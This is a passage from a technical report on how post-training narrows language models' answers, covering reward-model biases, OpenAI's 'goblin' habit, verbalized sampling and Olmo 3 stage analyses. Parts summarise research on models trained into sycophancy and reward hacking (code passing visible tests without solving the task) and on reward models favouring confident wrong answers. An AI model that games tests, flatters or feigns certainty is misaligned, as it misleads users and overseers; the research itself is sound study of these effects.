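
Recognition tuning leaves the narrow default in place. For cases where developers want a broader default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching (SDM). The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, such as half and half, and adds a second penalty for departing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

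Here p is the model's mix of perspectives, q is the target and λ is the strength of the new penalty. For a single prompt, the best share for a perspective s is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its target share:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)} \; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

In the earlier example, a 60% preference among raters became a 98% share of answers at β = 0.1. With an even target, that share would fall to 88% at λ = 0.1 and to 59% at λ = 1. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same perspective don't change, so the higher-scoring ones keep their advantage.

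The practical version is less exact. One language model judges whether a question involves the chosen dimension, and another rates the stance of each answer from 1 to 7. The training program keeps a running count of recent ratings and gives extra reward to answers whose stance has appeared less often than the target requires. It pools the ratings across questions because estimating a separate mix for each question would need many more samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Users as a whole would see both perspectives, but someone who asked the same question repeatedly might not.

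Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In the first run, which rewarded competitive achievement, the average probability of that pole rose from 43% to 97%. On power distance, the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 as answers spread to both ends of the scale.

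In the second run, the probability of indulgent answers, which the reward favored, rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence from the target on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Much of that drop came from fewer neutral answers, which the target excluded. Many of the individualism questions also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

Both runs tested the model's default behaviour, not its response to explicit instructions. SDM could widen the model's range of default behaviour without making it easier to steer, and the mathematics of SDM guarantees nothing about steerability.

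### Models trained for many purposes

Developers of commercial models train them on many instructions, not only on one side of a set of value questions. Some of these instructions ask for unusual views, which could prevent or reverse the loss. In the persona tests described earlier, models trained with RLHF expressed a requested view more often than models trained with SFT alone.

Later training stages don't necessarily remove the effect of an early bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They started with SFT and added one or two stages of SFT, DPO or GRPO, each with its own mix of the two parties' answers. They then told each model to disregard earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it agreed with less. The table covers models that ended with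 a balanced default.

| First training stage | Answers that switched, two stages | Answers that switched, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 58% | 38% |
| Republican | 7% | 1% |
| Democratic | 5% | 4% |

All these models behave much the same by default, but those with a one-sided first stage of training hardly respond to the instruction. A developer who corrects a biased default late in training may therefore still have a model that is resistant to the instruction.

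This experiment began with a base model and taught it little besides choosing numbered answers, so weak instruction-following may explain some of the resistance. Starting with balanced training didn't always keep models steerable, since those trained first on balanced data and then on Republican data switched only 10% of their answers. Liu and colleagues found that training still exaggerated the majority view when they mixed in general task data or started from instruction-tuned models. Those checks covered the models' default answers, not whether the models also resisted instructions.

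Training on ordinary instruction data can strengthen or weaken a model's use of its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on general instruction datasets, including Tülu and Alpaca, and tested them on prompts that contradicted facts learned in pretraining. The models relied on the prompt more at first, then less as training continued. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, SFT reduced OLMo 2's failures to recall information from its prompt from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts. DPO and reinforcement learning then had little further effect.

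Some resistance to a prompt is also useful. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured how often the models' answers followed those statements.

| Model | One false sentence: base / chat | Detailed false passage: base / chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% / 26.3% | 98.3% / 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% / 22.0% | 100% / 87.8% |
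| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% / 36.9% | 99.7% / 99.2% |

The chat models rejected a false claim stated in one bare sentence far more often than the base models did, but usually accepted the same claim in a detailed passage. Mostly the same attention heads, which carry information between tokens, controlled this choice in both versions. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the influence of existing parts rather than building new ones. Their test concerned facts, though, and a model can reasonably reject a false claim while still following a request for a different tone.

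Strengthening a prompt's effect is a more direct way to see whether a chat model still responds to instructions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, have the model compute its next-token probabilities twice, once with the desired system prompt and once with an ordinary assistant prompt, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$p_\alpha(w) \propto p_{\text{desired}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{desired}}(w)}{p_{\text{assistant}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

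Suppose the desired prompt raises the probability of a childlike word from 5% to 20%, while an adult alternative falls from 95% to 80%. Ordinary sampling would still usually produce the adult word, but with α = 2, the childlike word's probability rises to 85%. The method needs no training, but it can only amplify a response the model already has.

When told to act as a student who is weak at maths, Qwen2.5 14B still answered 91% of school maths problems correctly. Amplifying the instruction's effect at α = 2 cut its accuracy to 11%, so the instruction had already affected the model's probabilities, but usually not enough to change its answers. Low accuracy doesn't show that the model made the mistakes a real pupil would make. The same setting also lowered its accuracy when playing a strong student, from 92.5% to 75.5%. The model followed 67% of checkable instructions, such as length limits,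 without amplification, 68% at α = 1 and 61% at α = 2.

Released models differ greatly in how much amplification they need to play a weak student. Without any amplification, Llama 3.1 8B answered 43% of the problems correctly in that role. Olmo 3.1 32B answered only 19% correctly as a weak student, compared with 89% as a strong one. All three models are post-trained chat models, so post-training doesn't always make a model unable to play a weak student.

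## Reward signals that favour surface features

Developers usually try to reward quality or a personality, but surface features that often accompany it, such as length or a particular word, earn reward too. Training can then turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in how often a model uses a style.

Suppose raters always choose the clearer of two answers, and the clearer answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would still predict 70% of the choices correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would score the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the shorter one. At β = 0.1, training on that reward would multiply the odds of a long answer by nearly 4,800, although no rater cared about length. Real reward models use the whole text and learn something about clarity, so the bonus for length is normally smaller. But a model can often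 add words more easily than it can improve an explanation, so even a small bonus may lead to longer answers.

### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit to a reward signal.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

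Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

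The system prompt could explain part of this difference, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

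This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves, because answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward existed to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical answers would have been a stricter test.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1% to nearly 0.3% without it. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other answers.

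It also describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the habit from one model to the next. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| Some rewarded answers contain a creature word | Measured: answers with these words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The model uses the word more often during training | Measured, both with and without the Nerdy prompt |
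| Developers reuse the model's answers as examples for SFT | OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data but published no count |
| The examples make the model use the word even more | Inferred |

The last step is plausible because GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. But the two models differed in other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples. The spread during reinforcement learning may have happened without reused answers, since the same weights produce answers with and without the prompt.

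OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Its search had identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a stopgap instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the model was never to talk about such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

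The goblin case is good evidence that a reward can change a model's default style. It doesn't show that the model ignored requests to stop, because OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked. The em dash habit could have a similar origin, but confirming that would take the same kind of search through the reward signals.

### When a trained habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled test of how mentions of goblins spread, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that mentioned goblins, each copy under one of 15 system prompts, and then counted the mentions under the other prompts. They did the same for three other habits: short reasoning, sycophancy and reward hacking (in this case, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They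 trained 120 models in total.

Each model's gap is the habit's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentioned goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% elsewhere would have a gap of 60 points. A large gap means that the habit was largely confined to the training prompt.

Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some other prompts hardly spread. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this gap before training by measuring how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The distance correlated with the gap at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that a default persona influences the model under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects answers everywhere.

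To test this, they first trained a model under a playful prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no system prompt. This brought the playful prompt's activations much closer to the default. When they then taught the model a habit under the playful prompt, the gap was 5.6 points instead of 26.0 for sycophancy, but 51.3 instead of 61.9 for goblins, so most of the goblin habit stayed with the playful prompt. This makes OpenAI's account possible but doesn't confirm it, because a reward for a playful personality won't necessarily make a habit spread as far as the goblins did.

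Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a trained default can partly persist despite an explicit instruction against it. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when there was no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none.

The researchers also tried to stop habits from spreading by adding a KL penalty that preserves a chosen persona during training. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. They didn't test the penalty with a reward for personality.

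### Length, lists and confidence

Most reward models learn from raters' comparisons of answers, so a preference for long answers can start with the raters. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues had shown by 2024 that longer answers were over-represented among those raters chose.

The effect of length varies greatly between datasets. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found a much larger effect when people compared legal texts of different quality. The researchers regenerated the weaker text in 300 comparisons to reverse which text was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the better text's advantage over chance was associated with length. If the better text had won 80% of the original comparisons, about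 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length.

*JudgmentBench* points out that a preference for longer answers need not be a bias, because a good legal answer often has to cover exceptions and details. But raters can fall back on length when they have little time to read. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure may lead them to rely on superficial features. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

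People sometimes prefer the shorter of two answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from real chatbot comparisons in which the person preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the longer answer would get all of these pairs wrong.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

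An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose a correct answer after padding, and so sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The claim that reward models simply favour length is out of date, although all five models still had some length bias.

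The preference for confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models scored the direct one significantly higher, although the hedged one would be less misleading. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A chat model trained on such a reward could learn to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

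Reward models and people seem to agree more closely about lists than about vagueness or jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models' preferences between altered answers with people's preferences. They differed by about 15% on list-like structure and by more than 50% on vagueness and on jargon. A model trained on such a reward may therefore overuse lists because raters like them in single answers, even if those raters would tire of seeing them in every reply.

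The preference for length can also appear when training doesn't compare answers with each other. Some developers reward answers using a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should do. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that answers grew longer under this kind of training. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria that required something to be absent had no such link with length.

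### Why removing one bias can reveal another

If a reward model represents a bias as a single direction in its activations, developers can remove that direction without retraining it. Fein and colleagues computed a direction p for hedging in the same way as a persona vector, and scaled it to length one. They then subtracted the part of each activation h that lay along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

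This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models. The models still preferred direct answers to hedged ones where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but now preferred hedged answers where they ranked the plain ones wrongly. The same method reduced length bias in both directions without significantly lowering general accuracy.

It worked less well for sycophancy and for a newly identified bias, in which a reward model's score depends on how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing. These biases seem to be spread over several features, so removing one direction leaves much of the bias.

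Surface features also carry some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two methods of reducing the link between reward and length also made reward models less accurate. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Correcting one feature can also redirect training towards others that accompany it, as the title *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests. If a developer removes the reward for length, for example, a model might learn to sound more certain instead.

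These tests scored finished answers, mostly to prompts that didn't ask for a particular style, so they don't show whether reward models still score confident answers higher when the user has asked for caution.

### Typicality bias

Raters may also favour text that is simply familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and find easy-to-read text more convincing. They use the probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

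$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) The optimal model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). The typicality term contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

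If two answers are equally useful, training therefore increases the odds of the more familiar one relative to the reference model. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so starting odds of 2 to 1 become 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

The next table also applies the formula to the couplet from the start of the report, where "light" had a probability of 0.6, "moon" 0.3 and "rain" 0.1. The calculation assumes that all three words are equally good.

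| β, with α = 0.5 | Exponent | Odds that started at 2 to 1 | Share of "light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 2,048 to 1 | 99.95% |

The effect on equally useful answers is like lowering the sampling temperature for whole answers, but it is built into the model's weights. Better reward modelling wouldn't remove the effect because, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a reward model that reproduced raters' preferences perfectly would also reproduce this preference.

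To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

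The bias also appeared in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. These figures are weaker evidence because the researchers couldn't match the answers for correctness. One dataset also used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

Some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference, because answers in the HelpSteer pairs can be equally correct and still differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more probable and more useful than a muddled one that gets the same facts right.

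The estimate also doesn't fit directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose the reference model favours one 200-token answer over another by 2 to 1. Their total log-probabilities differ by 0.69, but their per-token averages differ by only about 0.0035. If raters respond to the average, then with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the odds would rise only from 2 to about 2.04. A difference of 0.1 per token, which a reader might notice, would multiply the odds by about 1.8. The exponent of 6 is therefore correct for the equation but could greatly overstate the effect on long answers.

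As written, the formula would also favour short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. This conflicts with many datasets, which favour long answers.

A reward for playfulness made "goblin" a common word, even though goblins are unusual in ordinary answers. Typicality bias can't explain this either, because a preference for familiar text would normally have made the word rarer.

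### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if training narrows the range of jokes a model gives when asked for one, a different kind of request might recover the others. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.

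In one example, five requests for a coffee joke all produced the same pun about coffee getting mugged, while a single request using verbalized sampling produced five different jokes. When a model was asked for stories starting with "Without a goodbye", all three published examples began with the disappearance of a character called Elara, a name that models overuse. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and the death of a DJ.

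The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They measured diversity from the average similarity of the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 100 is the most diverse. They also asked people to rate how different the two answers in a pair were, from 1 to 4. The "list" method asks for five answers at once, without probabilities.

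| Task and measure | One answer per request | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one at a time. The answers were only 6% to 20% more diverse than those from asking for a list without probabilities. For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories.

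Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered the quality of the smaller models' poems, but versions that added reasoning or several rounds of requests avoided most of this loss.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from including probabilities. The study asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o to list every answer they could, with and without probabilities. The score for each set was the total quality of its distinct answers divided by the best possible total. Some questions had a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and others were open-ended. The table gives scores for 50 answers.

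| Questions and model | All answers at once | With probabilities | System prompt based on the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Llama | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities improved the score slightly in one case and lowered it in the other three. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different prompts, mostly different models and different measures. Embeddings can spread out without an increase in the number of good, distinct answers. Both studies found that simply asking for several answers was a strong alternative.

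Asking for a long list can also lower the quality of the answers. In a wider test of 18 open models, Liu and colleagues found that a model chosen at random gave 27.8 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for all 50 at once, compared with 13.7 when asked for one at a time. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and it declined further down the list, so someone who needs one good answer may be better off asking for only one.

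### What the method reveals about the cause

When verbalized sampling works, it shows that the model can still produce answers it rarely gives to an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues tested this with requests for poems at each stage of Tülu 3 70B's training. With one poem per request, diversity fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 after each stage, so the trained model could still produce much of the variety that was missing from its ordinary answers.

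The method's success is much weaker evidence about why the variety became harder to reach. Narrow example answers, raters' preference for familiar text, and the feedback loop between equally good answers could each make a model repeat one joke, and in each case a request for five jokes might bring out others. The abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* still says that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, but the prompting results would look much the same if its role were minor.

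A more direct test would be to train two models on the same prompts, one with ordinary ratings and the other with ratings adjusted to remove the preference for typical text. If typicality bias is a main cause, the second model should give more varied answers when asked for one answer at a time. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in existing ratings and changed the prompts they gave to already trained models, but they didn't run this experiment.

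In their own results, about 71% of the fall in Tülu's diversity happened during SFT, before the model had trained on any comparisons between answers. Typicality bias may have contributed to the further fall during DPO, but it doesn't explain the larger loss during SFT. SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers, though. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on enough real survey responses, the variety of the models' answers moved close to that of the people surveyed.

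## Narrow example answers and chat formatting

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward, so if a model's answers narrow at that stage, as text-davinci-002's apparently did, the cause must be the example answers, their format or the way the model learns from them.

In SFT, a model gets the lowest loss by giving each answer the probability it has in the training data. If the examples cover only a few of the possible answers, a model that learns them perfectly will give only those few, even if no rater prefers them to the others.

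Developers now often take their examples from other language models, known as teachers. If half the examples come from each of two teachers, the effective number of answers in the mixture is at most twice the geometric mean of the teachers' own numbers. It reaches that limit only if the two never give the same answer. For example, if each teacher's stories have the equivalent of 1.5 equally common plots, the mixture has the equivalent of three at most, while a thousand human writers could supply far more.

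### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues used the released stages of Olmo 3 to find out where its answers lose variety. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times. Their main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of those 16 answers, which is zero if all of them mean the same thing.

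The versions belong to three lines. The reasoning line ("Think") was trained on worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The instruct line was trained on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third line, the six RL-Zero models, had only reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

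| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the reasoning line, nearly all the loss of variety came before DPO, the stage that trains on comparisons. After SFT, its answers were less varied than the instruct line's on 13 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teachers with related training cover only a small range of answers. DPO then had little variety left to remove, unlike in the instruct line.

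The two lines ended at almost the same level despite their different data. The researchers conclude that the data affect when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up. Broader examples may therefore only delay the narrowing if preference training follows.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. In the reasoning line's stories, semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model judge preferred these stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

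### Suppressing the written reasoning

The model in the reasoning line writes out its reasoning before each answer, which might itself make its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer immediately. Averaged over the 15 tasks, variety rose only from 0.117 to 0.142, compared with 0.323 for the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Training seems to have fixed the range of answers in the model's weights, and the reasoning mainly helps the model reach the right one reliably.

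Without the reasoning, variety in summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also roughly doubled in summaries of two sets of news articles. These results contradict the researchers' statement that variety did not recover on any task. But the summaries got worse. For the Reddit posts, the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the added variety may consist of bad summaries. On the other 12 tasks, variety changed by less than 0.06 in either direction.

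Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". This conclusion is too broad, because they removed only the reasoning. Other prompt changes, such as asking for several answers at once, have recovered some variety in other models.

### Wrong answers and different right answers

A model's answers can become less varied just because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts, always by the same method, and makes a different mistake in each of the other 8. Training that removes the mistakes makes the answers much more alike, but the model hasn't lost any correct method.

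Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all answers and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, variety among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final reasoning model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop about 70% as large, so most of the narrowing on this task affected correct answers too.

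The researchers put this share at 57% to 64% for the maths tasks, 83% for instructions that a program can check, 38% for one programming test and under 10% for another. These shares are rough, since the published averages give about 65% rather than 38% for the first programming test. The comparison also includes only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model did so on fewer prompts, probably the easier ones, so the two models' figures may cover different problems.

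Developers often improve accuracy by sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer, but this helps less when the model's correct answers are less varied. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the reasoning model without its reasoning both scored about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting over 16 attempts raised its score by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the other model.

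### What the three lines can't separate

The instruct line's developers started from the reasoning line's SFT model rather than the base model. That model had 38% of the base model's variety, and further SFT raised this to 62%. The "−38%" in the table is therefore the remaining gap from the base model, not a loss caused by the instruct line's own SFT stage. This suggests that broader examples can increase a narrow model's variety, but it doesn't show what the same examples would have done to the base model.

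Besides the number of teachers, the two lines' examples differ in subject, use of software tools and whether they include reasoning. A fairer test of the two-teacher explanation would keep the prompts the same and change only how many models wrote the answers.

The 93% for RL-Zero may look better than it is, because most of these models had changed little. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final reasoning model. Their stories did no better than the base model's. A version trained for longer on code is a partial exception. It solved about two-thirds of the problems in one programming test, far more than the base model, and its answers were as varied overall as the base model's. But its correct answers were less varied (0.071, against 0.123 for the base model's few correct ones).

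All 13 models are the same size and come from one family, and the main tests used a temperature of 0.6. Only the base model was also tested at 1.0, where its variety was 0.368 instead of 0.323. The effect of the higher temperature on the trained models' variety is unknown.

### Changing the variety of the examples

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on synthetic short stories with labelled topics. Every training set had about 200,000 stories, but the topics came from a list of 5, 14 or 48. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The same happened when the researchers varied the range of personas in the stories. The training sets were equal in size and the models received no reward, so this is strong evidence that narrow examples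 are enough to narrow what a model writes.

Springer and colleagues also found that stories became less varied as they added more ordinary instruction data. Skobelev and colleagues found that more data corrected a lack of variety, but they trained on answers from thousands of real people. Both results make sense if SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples.

They measured repetition as the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance is 0.38 (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If a model's answers split 80%, 15% and 5%, it is 0.665. Dividing the model's figure by the human figure gives a ratio of 1.75. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied.

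The researchers fine-tuned four chat models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one survey question. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B's was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The models' answers also moved much closer to the proportions in which people chose each option, which a ratio of 1 alone wouldn't guarantee.

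Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes made models narrower. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early on, then returned to 0.99 with enough data. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred varied answers could therefore end up with a narrower model.

Skobelev and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more in structure than human solutions did, while two Gemma models' programs varied less. The median ratios of model to human variation ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to 1.

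They also prove a limit on the mismatch. If p is the distribution of the target answers, q is the model's distribution, and C is the chance that two answers match, then

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. This limit is useful for survey questions but not for essays, because divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. Once the total reaches 1, the limit is also 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that anyway. A 500-token answer would need an average divergence below 0.002 per token to keep the limit under 1.

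SFT therefore need not narrow a model if the developer has enough answers from the right population. For most chat requests, however, developers have far fewer than thousands of real answers. The study also measured only the spread of the models' answers, not whether a model would express a minority opinion on request.

### Keeping the base model's variety

Springer and colleagues propose a way to learn from narrow examples without copying their narrow choice of content. They treat an answer y to a prompt x as the result of two steps. The model first chooses the content z, such as a topic and a setting, and then writes an answer that fits it:

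$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Ordinary SFT pulls both R, the choice of content, and Q, the writing, towards the examples. Annotation-anchored training aims to change only Q.

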